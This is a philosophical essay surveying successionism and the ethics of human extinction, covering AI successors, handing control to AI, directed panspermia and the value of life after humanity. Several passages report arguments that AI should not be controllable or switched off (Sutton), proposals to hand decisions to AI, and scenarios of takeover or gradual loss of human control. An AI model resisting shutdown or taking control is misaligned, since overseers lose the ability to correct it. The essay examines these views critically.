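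The llama story combines two separate complaints, that the chimpanzees are sterilised and that their line ends. If the chimpanzees' own evolved descendants sterilised them, their line would continue, but they would still have suffered a terrible wrong. If the chimpanzees instead grew fond of the llamas, freely chose to have no young and left the llamas the forest, nobody would have wronged them. Panickssery might still call this a loss, because the chimpanzees' line would have ended. Her preference for descendants explains that loss, but much of the horror of the original story comes from the sterilisation.

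A commenter on Panickssery's post replies that people also have an inborn wish to hurt those who oppose them, and that they are right to resist it. So a preference's biological origin does not show that we should act on it. Another commenter answers that love of one's own kind, unlike aggression, need not interfere with other things we want. But it would interfere if people had to choose between a world for humans and one with room for many kinds of happy minds. Philosophers have fuller defences of partiality to humanity, but Panickssery's is already a partial answer to Shiller, because most people don't regard love of their families as a bias to overcome.

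Some critics also accuse successionists of picking one abstract quality, such as intelligence or complexity, and then looking for something that has more of it. By this reasoning, someone who loves a forest for its greenery and birdsong should welcome greener plastic plants and louder mechanical birds. Defenders answer that a better forest would not be plastic. It might have giant trees, more wildlife and no mosquitoes, and many people who love forests would be delighted with it. Similarly, someone who had known a wise and compassionate machine for years might want it as an heir without having any theory of value. Both sides have a point, because a better forest is possible but a list of a forest's good qualities is a poor guide to making one.

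### Why the idea might spread

Kulveit is more interested in why people find successionism attractive than in whether it is true. Many people who build advanced AI know the arguments that it could be disastrous but want to think of themselves as good. Successionism relieves this tension by making them the heroes of a story with a happy ending. Kulveit expects such ideas to draw on older ones, including contempt for human weakness, belief in inevitable progress and the movement to extend moral concern to those once excluded.

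He offers this as a theory of how ideas spread and does not test it with data. One commenter objects that he should have answered his opponents' arguments before explaining their psychology, and adds that someone could write much the same article about people who worry about AI. The complaint is fair, because a comforting idea can still be true.

Kulveit adds some direct arguments in an appendix. He accuses successionists of defending the modest claim that some kind of succession might one day be good, then treating this as support for whatever succession is likely to happen soon. He also thinks people should first find out how wise they can become, individually and together. A wiser humanity might still choose to hand over the future, but its decision would deserve more trust than ours.

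### Are machines like children?

Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for computing in 2025, compares AI systems to children. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes him asking whether parents would want a button to turn their child off if it did the wrong thing. He thinks people too readily assume they should control AI. Asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, he replied that he saw nothing "sacred about human DNA".

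Parents and children usually have several links at once, and an AI system trained on human writing has some of them.

| Link | A child | An AI system trained on human writing |
|---|---|---|
| Descent | Inherits genes from two parents | Has no genes, but its abilities come from what people wrote |
| Upbringing | Grows up with particular people over many years | Developers train and correct it, often within months |
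| Likeness | Has the same kind of body, needs and feelings | Uses language much as people do, but has no human body or childhood |
| Mutual care | Usually loves its parents and is loved by them | Some people care about it, but nobody knows whether it can care about them |

Adoption shows that parents and children do not need to share DNA, so Sutton is right that DNA is not what matters most. But in adoption, years of shared life and affection make up for the missing genetic link, and with AI those ties are the weakest or most uncertain. It is also unclear who the parents are. Most people whose writing trained these systems never chose to have such a child, and a few companies decide how it is brought up.

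Robin Hanson thinks AI systems are literally our descendants. His *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* defines descendants as later things that resemble an earlier thing because it caused them to, and that tend to cause similar things in turn. By this definition, a novel can be its author's descendant, and so technically can a pebble that moves because someone kicked another pebble into it. He thinks we should favour descendants that inherit more from us, need our support, do little harm to our other descendants and are likely to spread. He expects advanced AI to do well on these criteria because it is absorbing almost all our culture.

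The definition of a descendant is clear, but so broad that being one no longer gives anyone much reason to care. A commenter on Hanson's post says that people love particular human beings, and humanity in general, but rarely value descendants just for being descendants. Hanson's own criteria also count against some successors, such as an AI that killed everyone, because it would have harmed all our other descendants.

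The off-button shows where the comparison with children helps and where it fails. If an AI were conscious, killing it for a small mistake could be a serious wrong, as Sutton suggests. But parents control small children and give them more freedom as they learn to use it well. Even adults live under laws, and no single adult is powerful enough to take over the world. The comparison therefore supports trusting AI systems gradually, as they earn it, much more than giving up control of them from the start.

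The analogy with children gives even less support to replacing humanity. Children normally inherit their parents' house after the parents die of causes the children had no part in. A son who evicts his parents, or kills them for the house, cannot justify this by saying he would have inherited it eventually.

### Inheriting values and imitating them

The AI researcher in New York believed that the human spirit would live on because machines had learned from human writing. But a language model learns from a torturer's memoirs as well as a saint's, and can imitate either. Learning how generous people talk does not necessarily make a model generous, just as an actor who plays a generous man every night may still be mean to everyone backstage.

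A machine would continue human values only if it cared about what we care about, and did so because we do. Training on human writing can meet the second condition, since the model's behaviour comes from us, but it is unclear whether the model cares about anything. Kind aliens would be the opposite case, since they might share our values without having got them from us.

An essay in Berfrois proposes a "Shakespeare test" for future civilisations, which asks whether their members could still appreciate Shakespeare and whether his work still reflected anything in their lives. The second question is more useful for AI, because a chatbot can already write a competent essay on *King Lear*, but this doesn't show that it experiences anything like the play's family conflict or loss of power. A civilisation of such machines could keep discussing the plays without getting anything from them that Shakespeare's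 audiences would have recognised.

A machine that at first only imitates values could still come to hold them. Small children say "thank you" long before they feel grateful, and some become grateful through the habit. People could test for this change in a machine by checking whether it kept to its values when nobody rewarded it, when keeping to them put it at a disadvantage, and in situations unlike any in its training. Bentham's Bulldog recommends checks of this kind, such as watching how a system behaves when it has an important opportunity to misbehave, or examining its internal workings for hidden motives. These checks would give good evidence about how the system acts, but they might not show whether it feels anything.

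A successor that inherited our values might later change them. Bentham's Bulldog wants AI systems to revise their values in response to good arguments, and fears that they might otherwise preserve the moral mistakes of the twenty-first century. On this view, people should mainly pass on the habit of moral reflection. They would then be accepting the risk of value drift, with only the machines' good reasoning to protect them.

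### Handing over and losing control

Someone can want AI to make the important decisions without wanting humanity to die out. People could live happily for thousands of years under machine government, or they could die out while still in control. Bentham's Bulldog argues for giving AI most high-stakes decisions, but only after it has met six conditions: it should have no hidden plans, be good at philosophy, be willing to change its values, have otherwise stable preferences, be far more intelligent than we are, and have done well with less important decisions first.

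Bentham's Bulldog compares a handover to AI with representative democracy, in which citizens already hand power to others. But citizens can vote out a bad government. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that a full handover would eventually give AI control of the legal system, and it is hard to see how people could then take power back from an AI that had only seemed to meet all six conditions.

One objection to a handover is that it would take away people's say in their own future. Bentham's Bulldog replies that digital minds may one day greatly outnumber us, and that denying them political rights would exclude far more individuals. This reply would be powerful if such minds already existed and could suffer. It is a weaker reason to create them, because a government that created billions of new voters could not claim that the original voters had agreed to what followed.

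Bentham's Bulldog also guesses that a world run by the correct values would be more than ten times as good as a compromise between reasonable moral views, which would itself be more than ten times as good as a world that nobody steered by any moral view. Bentham's Bulldog expects human control to lead to the unsteered world, which would then have less than 1 percent of the best world's value. On these figures alone, a handover with a 2 percent chance of the best world and a 98 percent chance of a worthless one would be better than keeping control. Bentham's Bulldog does not recommend such a gamble, and the six conditions are meant to prevent it. But anyone who finds the gamble absurd has a reason to distrust the guesses.

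By late 2026, people in the industry were arguing about "handoverism", the plan to let AI take charge. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism* cites a report by the news site Axios that many people at Anthropic thought humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligent AI, and that executives elsewhere were objecting. Mowshowitz thinks most AI companies know that a handover is unpopular but have no better plan. The only better alternative he knows of is not to build superintelligent AI.

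A takeover, by contrast, happens without people's consent, whether the machines use force or deceive people into agreeing. Humanity could also lose control without either a handover or a takeover. Dean Ball's *The Silent Consensus*, based on a lecture at Harvard, describes a company whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts and manufacture goods better than people can, so human managers only slow it down. Its owners have a strong incentive to stop interfering, and their competitors soon do too. If this happened throughout the economy, markets might come to serve machines more than people, even though each owner had decided only how to run one company and nobody had asked the public whether it wanted a successor.

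## Life that goes on with no heirs of ours

Machines that took over from humanity would at least have learned from human writing. But the life that comes after us might neither descend from us nor have learned from us, or its link to us might be so weak that hardly anyone would call it kinship. If such a future could still be good, its value would have to come from something other than continuing humanity.

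### Sending microbes to another planet

The chemist Michael Mautner wants people to spread life to other solar systems, a project usually called directed panspermia. His *Life-Centered Ethics, and the Human Future in Space* proposes using solar sails to carry capsules of microbes to young stars, perhaps with plant spores and the cysts of microscopic animals to give evolution a head start. The microbes would be distant relatives of ours, since all known life shares an ancestor, but they would carry no human culture. Whatever evolved from them might never learn that we had existed. If humans then died out and left nothing else, that would be humanity's final extinction but not the end of life.

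Mautner's "biotic ethics" values the cycle that all known cells share, in which genes code for proteins and proteins help copy the genes. His "panbiotic ethics" adds the aim of spreading this cycle as widely as possible. He argues that organisms behave exactly as if they were trying to survive and multiply, and that if two things are identical in everything we can observe, they are identical in fact. He concludes that life has a purpose, to continue, and that we share it because we are alive. On this view, acts that protect life are good and self-extinction is the ultimate evil.

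But a river behaves as if it were trying to reach the sea, and nobody has a duty to help it. Organisms also don't behave as if they were trying to preserve life in general. A cuckoo, for example, spreads its own genes at the expense of other birds. Mautner accepts that all ethics is subjective, so he could drop the argument about purpose and value life for its own sake.

He measures success by adding up the mass of living things over time:

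BIOTA = ∫ *B*(*t*) d*t*

Here *B*(*t*) is the total living mass at time *t*, and the result is in kilogram-years. Mautner estimates that the carbon-rich asteroids could support 6 × 10²⁰ kilograms of living matter. If that mass lasted for the Sun's remaining five billion years, the total would be 3 × 10³⁰ kilogram-years.

The formula does not distinguish between kinds of life. Bacteria on Earth outweigh people by roughly a thousand to one, so one year of bacteria counts for as much as a thousand years of humanity. Mautner says that quality of life matters too and that we may wish to maximise conscious life, but the formula includes neither. He also thinks life should last as long as possible, but a population ten thousand times larger would get the same score if it lasted a ten-thousandth as long. Machines would score nothing, which is why he wants biological brains to stay in control.

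Sivula (2022), in *The Cosmic Significance of Directed Panspermia*, argues for seeding other planets with life without assuming that life has a purpose. Earth will remain habitable for another 1 to 3.5 billion years, while some dim stars will shine for trillions. Life may be rare in our galaxy, and humanity may destroy itself before it sends any elsewhere. Since Sivula holds that it is better for life to exist than not, he concludes that people have a duty to seed other planets unless something outweighs it. He adds that even someone unsure whether more life is good should lean towards seeding, because creating life is not bad on any reasonable view, other things being equal.

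Seeding a planet might be harder to justify if it already had life of its own. Mautner replies that we have no evidence of life elsewhere, that seeding a few hundred systems would leave hundreds of billions untouched, and that if our microbes did meet local ones, the two might merge and life would benefit. The last reply is too optimistic. Sivula mentions the damage that introduced rabbits and foxes did in Australia, and a mission that wiped out the only other life in the galaxy would be a disaster by Mautner's own standard. Checking for life first would be hard. McKay, Davies and Worden warn, in a paper discussed in Centauri Dreams' *The Ethics of Directed Panspermia*, that alien life might be abundant and still give no sign we would recognise. Sivula thinks mission planners could reduce the risk by choosing very young planets, or ones where life could thrive but could not have started.

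### What might evolve there

Microbes presumably can't suffer, but over billions of years their descendants might. A female bullfrog lays 6,000 to 20,000 eggs in a season. In a stable population, on average only two of the young she produces in her lifetime survive to breed. Many of the others die before they can feel anything, but the rest starve, fall ill or get eaten.

Kahane argues in *Was Evolution Worth It?* that animals who die within days of birth have little chance to enjoy anything that would make up for a painful death. If most sentient animals live like this, suffering has probably far outweighed pleasure over the course of evolution, and the excess of suffering was already enormous when the first humans appeared. It would keep growing if humanity died out and no other intelligent beings replaced it. Kahane considers this argument nearly conclusive if fish can feel pain, and weaker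 if only mammals can.

Someone who finds the sum too uncertain could still oppose seeding. *The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth* gives a reason to delay that also applies to machine successors, which is that people could hardly undo the step. It also argues that natural selection would probably produce pain elsewhere, because pain is an efficient way of keeping animals out of danger. Opposing seeding doesn't commit anyone to killing existing wild animals, just as we can condemn a couple who conceive a child intending to abandon it without wanting to kill orphans.

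Soryl and Sandberg (2025), in *To seed or not to seed*, recommend a temporary moratorium. Sandberg, in *Sowing Seeds in the Cosmos*, explains that one of them leans towards valuing life itself and the other towards valuing how living beings feel, so people can agree to wait without agreeing on what matters. A delay of a thousand years would lose fewer than one in a million of the galaxies now within reach. There are billions of these, and according to Centauri Dreams, Soryl and Sandberg estimate that the expansion of the universe puts three more out of reach every year.

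Centauri Dreams doubts that this worry would stop anyone, because all life involves suffering and we choose to live anyway. But an adult who chooses to go on living decides for herself and has something to lose. The people who launched the probe would have made that choice for a tadpole that dies in its first week.

A better defence is that a seeded planet might eventually produce a civilisation. One contributor to the forum thread *Does utilitarian longtermism imply directed panspermia* calls seeding a "biotic hedge" against a universe with no intelligent life. Suppose the suffering on a seeded planet counts as −1, a civilisation there would be worth *V*, and the chance of getting one is *p*. Seeding then does more good than harm on average only if *pV* is greater than 1. Nobody knows *p* or *V*, but if *p* were one in a thousand, the good of a civilisation would have to be more than a thousand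 times as great as the harm of the suffering.

Even a positive total might not make the suffering worth it. Kahane distinguishes whether a history is good overall from whether its evils were necessary for its good. Perhaps Bach could not realistically have existed without hundreds of millions of years of predation, but Kahane adds that this would not entitle anyone to start such a process deliberately. People who send probes have alternatives, such as settling other planets themselves or leaving them empty.

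### The jellyfish's history of the world

The next intelligent species might evolve on Earth without any help from us. Daniel Quinn's novel *Ishmael* (1992) contains a story, set half a billion years ago, in which an anthropologist asks a jellyfish for its people's creation myth. The jellyfish replies indignantly that its people are rational and have no myths. It then describes the birth of the universe, the formation of the solar system and the slow development of life from microbes to more complex forms, until "finally jellyfish appeared". Its account of the events is roughly right, but it wrongly treats its own species as the end of the process.

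One reader, retelling the story in an online forum, suggests that humans may be at a similar point on a much longer timeline. The reader would call it a win if we disappeared but a higher form of sentience, whether an AI or another species, went on. The reader does not suggest that anyone should try to bring this about, but wonders whether we might block the next step by working so hard to preserve ourselves.

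The story is a good reply to anyone who thinks that history was leading up to us, but it also undermines the idea of a next step. The jellyfish thinks its kind is the best because it came last, and anyone who expects our replacements to be higher because they come later makes much the same mistake. Evolution is not a ladder, and the jellyfish alive today are not a stage on the way to us. Tapeworms descend from worms that had a gut, but they lost it because they absorb their host's food and don't need one.

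"Higher" could mean more intelligent, more sensitive, happier or kinder, and these need not go together. A species that felt everything twice as strongly would have better pleasures and worse pains. Stapledon's Great Brains were intelligent but not kind. If "higher" means kinder and happier, the standard is clear, but it comes from ethics, since natural selection does not favour kindness or happiness as such. By that standard the forum reader's conclusion is plausible. Happy lives and generous acts don't seem to require a human body, and a world with many of both would be better than an empty one, though it would be a win for the beings who lived there and not for the people who had died.

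Sivula gives three reasons for doubting that another species would take over spreading life. Large brains use a lot of energy and their benefits may rarely outweigh this, an intelligent species might never develop advanced technology, and one that did might not care about seeding planets. The first two are also reasons not to count on another civilisation. Our species appeared 66 million years after the dinosaurs died out, and there is time for at least fifteen more intervals of that length before Earth becomes uninhabitable. That is little comfort unless we know how likely intelligence is to evolve in each.

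Our own existence is poor evidence that evolution tends to produce intelligence. Bostrom observes in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) that any beings who ask whether it does will find that it produced intelligence in their own past, because planets where it didn't have nobody to ask the question.

### A busy world with nobody in it

In that paper, Bostrom mainly challenges the belief that evolution will keep producing more worthwhile forms of life. He describes a future in which minds run on computers and can hand over parts of their work to specialised programs. Someone might first hire a program to do her arithmetic, then another to put her thoughts into words, and eventually one to make her decisions. Those who insist on doing their own thinking become like hobbyists who knit their own cardigans, and more efficient competitors crowd them out. The result might be an immensely complex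 economy of programs trading with one another, in which nothing is conscious.

In Bostrom's other example, the workers are still conscious but have given up jokes, music, play and love. He suggests that some of these activities evolved partly to show potential mates and allies that a person was healthy or clever. If minds could inspect one another directly, such displays would be a waste of effort, and beings who worked all the time would outcompete those who still spent time on them.

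Both stories begin with people, but much the same economy could arise on a planet no human had ever heard of. If nothing in that economy were conscious, nobody would enjoy the goods its factories made.

Life that went on without any heirs of ours would still be an evolutionary success. Natural selection makes whatever leaves more copies of itself more common, whether or not the copies are worth having. A gene that made its carriers miserable would spread if it also gave them more surviving children. Dodos may have had pleasant enough lives on Mauritius, but that didn't protect them from sailors, rats and pigs.

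Survival and value overlap in some ways. Pain and pleasure probably evolved because they helped animals to survive, and a life has to last for a while to be much good. But any overlap depends on circumstances, and Bostrom argues that these can change. He thinks the only remedy may be global coordination, so that some authority could tax or restrict the most ruthless competitors and let other ways of living survive. Such an authority would have to be very powerful, which is a danger in itself.

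### The last man

If a world without consciousness can have no value, then it would not matter what happened to Earth's forests once every conscious creature had died. Many people find this hard to accept, and the philosopher Richard Routley (later Richard Sylvan) gave an argument for rejecting it.

Routley (1973), in *Is there a need for a new, an environmental ethic*, imagines the last human being, who spends his remaining time painlessly destroying every living thing he can. Routley thought Western ethics rested on the principle that people may do as they like if they don't harm other people or do themselves irreparable harm. The last man has no other people to harm, so if he does wrong, there must be more to ethics than that principle.

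This is a strong argument against the principle, but a weaker one for value without valuers, because his act could be wrong for other reasons. He kills animals that would have enjoyed their lives, so suppose that all sentient animals are already dead. He may prevent another intelligent species from evolving, so suppose that the Sun is about to make Earth sterile. He may seem vicious because he enjoys wrecking things, so suppose that he burns the last forest to keep warm when a coat would have been enough. With each change it becomes less obvious that he does wrong, though some people will still think so.

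Someone who thinks value depends on valuers can accept that judgement too. The people imagining the story are valuers, and they judge the last man as people who care about forests for the forests' own sake. A woman can want her children to be happy after her death, when she is no longer there to want it. Similarly, people can value a forest that will outlast them. J. Baird Callicott, an American environmental philosopher, calls such values "anthropogenic" because they come from people, but denies that they are centred on people.

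Routley can say that forests would have value even in a universe where no one had ever cared about them. On Callicott's view, it is hard to see how they could. The last man example cannot settle this disagreement, because our reaction to him is itself an act of valuing. Weber (2017), in *Intrinsic Value and the Last Last Man*, sees a similar difficulty. The last man may still be too closely tied to humanity for the example to show what nature is worth on its own.

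The example also works without the man. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore compared a beautiful world with a heap of filth, neither of which anyone would ever see, and thought it better for the beautiful world to exist. Charles Cockell, whose argument Sivula discusses, asks which we would destroy if we had to choose, a planet with life or one without. Most of us would presumably spare the planet with life. But we would still be the ones choosing, so our preference is better evidence of what we value than of what would have value without us.

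### Judging a world without us

An impersonal standard judges a world by what it contains, whether or not the result is good for us. Mautner's standard is the amount of life. Another is welfare, or how well things go for beings who can feel. A third is conscious appreciation, such as understanding a proof, loving a friend or being moved by music. Kahane discusses a related view that knowledge, art and deep relationships are worth far more than simple pleasures.

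| What exists or happens after humanity | Value lies in life | Value lies in welfare | Value lies in conscious appreciation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A planet that only ever has microbes | Good | Neutral | Neutral |
| A seeded planet full of wild animals | Good | Bad, if suffering outweighs pleasure | Little value, unless some animals can appreciate things |
| A new intelligent species on Earth | Good, if it protects life | Depends on how it lives and how it treats other animals | Good, if it appreciates what is worth appreciating |
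| A complex economy with no consciousness | No value, and a loss if it replaced living things | Neutral | Neutral |
| The end of all plants and microbes, after the last animal has died | Very bad | Neutral, unless it prevents later happiness | Neutral, unless it prevents later appreciation |

A person can hold more than one of these views. Sivula notes that someone might think a galaxy with life is better as a whole even if it contains more suffering than happiness. That person would have to say how much suffering a living planet is worth. *The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth* argues that it is presumptuous to decide that another being ought to exist because of some good unrelated to how its life feels. This objection is persuasive when the life in question is mostly pain, but it doesn't apply to a planet of moss, because nothing there can be wronged.

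Sivula also reverses Routley's example. The last person alive knows that all life on Earth will die out painlessly after her death. With some effort she could save fragments of it, but she doesn't bother. Sivula expects most of us to think this is wrong. If the last person could launch a capsule of microbes, Mautner would tell her to do it, while someone who cares only about welfare might urge her not to. The moratorium makes sense for a civilisation that can use the time to learn more, but she has nobody to leave the decision to, so waiting amounts to choosing a lifeless planet.

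## What would be lost if humanity ended and something good followed

Suppose humanity's successors do well by any reasonable standard. They are conscious, kind and happy, and they look after the planet. People might still have reason to regret their own end, because someone can regret a loss without thinking the world has become worse. A man can be glad that his daughter has taken a job abroad, where she will be happier, and still miss her every day.

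### Going extinct and being extinct

Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, distinguishes the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct, much as philosophers distinguish dying from being dead. Nearly everyone agrees that the process would be bad if it involved suffering or early death. Torres sorts philosophers into three groups by their views on being extinct.

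On an equivalence view, extinction is exactly as bad as the suffering and early deaths involved in going extinct, so it would not be bad at all if everyone freely chose to have no children. Torres holds a qualified version of this view. On a further-loss view, being extinct is also bad because it rules out such things as future happiness, art and knowledge. Pro-extinctionists think being extinct would be better than continuing to exist, although most reject killing as a means of extinction.

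Torres applies these views to a superintelligent AI that kills everyone, and to one that persuades people to stop having children, so that the species dies out over about 120 years. Torres mostly assumes that the AI has no moral value. If flourishing successors take humanity's place, the verdicts seem to be as follows.

| View | People choose to die out and nothing follows | People choose to die out and good successors follow | Successors kill everyone and then flourish |
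|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Not bad | Not bad | Very bad, because of the killing |
| Further-loss | Very bad | Depends on whether the successors make up for what was lost | Very bad, and worse if the successors don't make up for what was lost |
| Pro-extinctionist | Better than continuing | Depends on what was wrong with human existence | The killing is very bad, whatever comes after it |

Pro-extinctionists would disagree with one another about the successors. Schopenhauer thought life consists of endless need and boredom, and he would presumably have said the same of any conscious being with desires. An environmentalist who wants humans gone for the sake of other species could welcome successors who left the forests alone.

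Further-loss theorists also disagree, because they count different losses. The astronomer Carl Sagan calculated that about 500 trillion people would be born if humanity lasted another ten million years at a constant population. If the loss is those happy lives, 500 trillion equally happy successors would make up for it. The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes", but his utilitarianism would not support that judgment if happier beings took the children's place.

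Owen Clifton, in an abstract published by Queen's University, objects that a dystopia could contain more total happiness than a utopia, even though saving the utopia would matter far more. He asks whether the value of rational activity explains this better than the value of happiness does. If so, machines that reason well might supply what matters, whatever their ancestry.

The other reasons for regret are easier to assess if nobody is killed. In what follows, assume that people choose to have fewer children, the last humans die of old age, and the successors treat people well throughout.

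### Humanity as something to cherish

Frick's view that humanity is valuable for its own sake can explain why people might regret giving way to something better. G. A. Cohen defended a similar attitude to valuable things in general. Someone who loves an old village church doesn't want it replaced, even by a finer one. Mogensen's *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* cites both Cohen and Frick for the idea that humanity is the kind of existing thing we should conserve.

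Whether successors could preserve this value depends on where it comes from. In a passage Finneron-Burns quotes, Frick names humanity's capacities for complex language, rational thought, moral response, art and science, and its sense of history. Machines might have all of these. Frick also imagines successive human generations that each start from scratch, knowing nothing of those before. He thinks the species would survive in this case, but without much of what we mean by "humanity". By that standard, machines that remembered our history and continued our sciences might preserve more of what Frick values than those generations would.

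Redesigned descendants who kept our culture would be safer successors, because they would continue both the culture and the human line. An unrelated species with the same capacities could be just as valuable, but it would be a separate valuable thing, not a continuation of humanity.

Fanciullo (2024) argues in *Why prevent human extinction?* that views like Frick's lead to conflicts they cannot plausibly resolve, because humanity's own value can compete with the welfare of future lives. For example, people might have to choose between another million years of human lives barely worth living and successors with splendid lives. If humanity's value always came first, no amount of happiness could justify letting humanity end. If welfare always came first, humanity's own value would never affect the decision. Any position in between needs a way to weigh the two against each other.

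This is a serious difficulty for anyone who wants to use Frick's view to decide what to do, but less of one for using it to explain regret. The woman who loves the church may agree that the town needs a hospital on the site, have no idea how to weigh the church against the hospital's patients, and still be sorry to see the church go.

### Projects that need a future

In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Samuel Scheffler asks readers to imagine that they will live to a normal age but the Earth will be destroyed thirty days after they die. In a second story, nobody dies early, but everyone becomes infertile and no more people are born. Scheffler expects many people in these stories to lose interest in what they were doing. A cancer researcher, for example, might see little point in work that would take fifty years to produce a treatment. He concludes that people rely on strangers living after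 them much more than they realise.

In a later passage that Torres quotes, Scheffler adds that valuing something normally involves wanting it to last. People who expected extinction would therefore grieve for singing, friendship and jokes as well as for their own unfinished work. Torres agrees that the last generations might suffer in a way that other disaster victims do not, because nobody could truthfully reassure them that it wasn't the end of the world. That reassurance would be at least half true if good successors were on the way.

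Trisel argued in *Human Extinction and the Value of Our Efforts* (2004), nine years before Scheffler's book, that people greatly exaggerate how pointless life would be without later generations. We can judge our efforts by reasonable standards that don't require a lasting effect. A nurse who eases a patient's pain has done something worthwhile even if the world ends next month. Michael Cholbi accepts that people have reason to hope that others will live after them, but doubts that this hope requires the outlook Scheffler describes.

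Scheffler seems right about some projects and Trisel about others. The projects that do need a future also need different successors:

- A mathematician who hopes that someone will complete her proof could be satisfied by machines, or even by an unrelated species that found her notes.
- A poet needs readers who care about some of the things she cared about, which they might do whether they were redesigned humans or machines.
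- A cancer researcher has nothing to offer machines that can't get cancer, though he might not mind if they made his work unnecessary.
- A grandmother who teaches a dying language to children so that her family will go on speaking it wants a family to speak it.

Jonathan Knutzen's *Unfinished Business* develops the philosopher Jonathan Bennett's related idea that early extinction would be unfortunate because humanity would leave important tasks undone. Torres quotes a 1971 list of such tasks that includes world peace and "the brotherhood of man". Machines could finish our physics and keep the peace, but they could not bring about the brotherhood of man without people.

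### What the living owe the dead

Patrick Kaczmarek and SJ Beard argue in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* (2020) that dying out could be wrong even if everyone alive agreed to it. Earlier people gave up their lives, health and livelihoods for posterity. Choosing extinction would wrong them by making their sacrifices less worthy.

Most people think that a son who breaks a promise to his dying mother has wronged her, so the fact that the dead will never find out is not a decisive reason to doubt that we can wrong them. A stronger objection to the idea that we owe it to them to continue the species is that most of their sacrifices had more limited aims. A soldier who died so that his grandchildren could live in freedom got what he wanted if they did. Parents who save for their daughter's education have given her a gift, and she does not betray them by having no children. If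 we strictly owed it to the past to continue the species, every generation would have to produce another one, however miserable its lives would be.

The argument works better for people who knowingly started something that would take many generations. Whether successors could make their work worthwhile depends on what they hoped for. Someone who spent her life trying to end slavery would have little to complain about if the successors were machines and none of them kept slaves. But a farmer who spent forty years clearing stones so that his family would always have the land would not get what he wanted if machines had it instead.

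Some of the dead may also have hoped that people would remember them. The German philosopher Günther Anders, whom Torres quotes, thought that extinction would make the dead die a second time, because everything would then be "as if they had never been". Successors could prevent this by keeping our records and caring about the people in them. Machines might do this well, while redesigned descendants who had lost all interest in history would not do it. Even an unrelated species might, if its archaeologists were curious enough about us.

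### The human prejudice

In "The Human Prejudice", the essay on which Finneron-Burns draws, Bernard Williams defends putting human beings first, a preference that critics compare with racism. He replies that humans are important to one another, and that people can hold this preference without thinking humans are important to the universe. "She's a human being" is a reason that people can give openly for helping someone, whereas racists have usually felt they had to support their preference with false claims about other races.

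Williams then imagines that wise, fair-minded and benevolent aliens come to Earth, study us, and conclude that things here will never improve until humans are gone. Some humans might find the aliens' arguments convincing and want to help them. Williams thinks the question to ask those humans is "Which side are you on?"

Peter Singer, who has long argued against favouring our own species, replies that people ask "which side are you on?" during wars and ethnic conflicts to make any doubt look like treason. He is right that loyalty can't justify everything. If humans were enslaving the aliens, that question would be a terrible answer to anyone who objected. But the humans in Williams's story are defending their own lives, and people may do that without first proving that they deserve to live more than their attackers do.

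His question has much less force if the successors are peaceful, because there are no longer two sides in a fight. An attachment to our own kind remains, like the family feeling to which Panickssery appeals. Shiller would call this attachment a bias, and it may well be one if people use it to deny others a good life. But being sad that there will be no more people does not seem biased.

Successors could satisfy this attachment only by becoming part of what people mean by "us". Redesigned descendants raised by human parents probably would, and machines might after living with people for generations, as an adopted child becomes part of a family. Strangers from another planet could not, however admirable they were. The successors would presumably have a similar attachment to one another, and Williams gives people no reason to think less of it than of their own. Partiality therefore explains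 why each group would mourn its own end, but it is not a basis for deciding which group should have the future.

### Does it matter when humanity ends?

In *On becoming extinct*, Lenman (2002) argues that from an impersonal point of view it does not matter when humanity disappears. Humanity will end eventually, and he sees no grand story of human existence that an early ending would spoil. He still thinks people can reasonably care about extinction for local and personal reasons. They want someone to come after them and think about them and their work, much as they want children. Other concerns can outweigh this wish, for example if the children would have terrible lives. Trisel finds the impersonal part of the argument convincing.

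The timing of an event can matter even if the event is inevitable. Everyone dies, but dying at twenty is usually much worse than dying at eighty. Lenman can answer that an early death is bad for the person who dies, whereas a species has no life of its own to enjoy. A further-loss theorist would object that a longer future contains more good lives, and Lenman's argument is unlikely to persuade those who think that adding a happy person makes the world better. Frick's view offers another reply to Lenman, since people who cherish something usually want to keep it for as long as they can, even though it can't last for ever.

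If Lenman is right, his argument also weakens the case for hurrying to create successors. If it makes no difference to the universe whether humans last another thousand years or another million, it is hard to see why it should matter when the successors start. The personal reasons he gives for wanting someone to come after us could be met by nonhuman successors, but only if they would take an interest in us.

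### What people say about extinction

*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) reports studies of what people think about human extinction, which philosophers often guess at. In a first survey of 183 Americans, 78 percent said that extinction would be bad. The main experiments tested whether people thought it would be uniquely bad, using a comparison adapted from Parfit. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of people, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the difference was greater between the first two or the last two. Schubert and colleagues counted those who chose the last two as finding extinction uniquely bad.

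Other groups read different versions. In one, the victims were zebras, and in another, the catastrophe made people infertile instead of killing them. A third group got a reminder to think about the long-term consequences, and a fourth read that humanity would have a very long and happy future unless everyone died. The table shows the share who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who ranked the outcomes as expected.

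| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| People die | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras die | 44% | 35% | Not tested |
| People become infertile | 47% | 29% | Not tested |
| People die, with a reminder about the long term | 50% | 39% | Not tested |
| People die, and any survivors reach a utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% |

The samples contained 1,251, 855 and 196 people. Schubert and colleagues also tested 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. Of those who gave the expected ranking, 86 percent found extinction uniquely bad in the basic version and 95 percent in the utopian one.

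Schubert and colleagues conclude that most people focus on the immediate deaths and overlook the long term unless something draws their attention to it. The results for the basic version are weaker support for equivalence views than they may seem, because the test can miss people who hold a further-loss view. The first difference is the death of 80 percent of humanity, and the second is the death of the remaining 20 percent plus any further loss from extinction. If participants simply added up the harm, they would choose the second difference only if they thought the further loss was worse than the deaths of another 60 percent of humanity, or nearly five billion people. Someone who thought it was as bad as a billion deaths would hold a further-loss view but choose the first difference.

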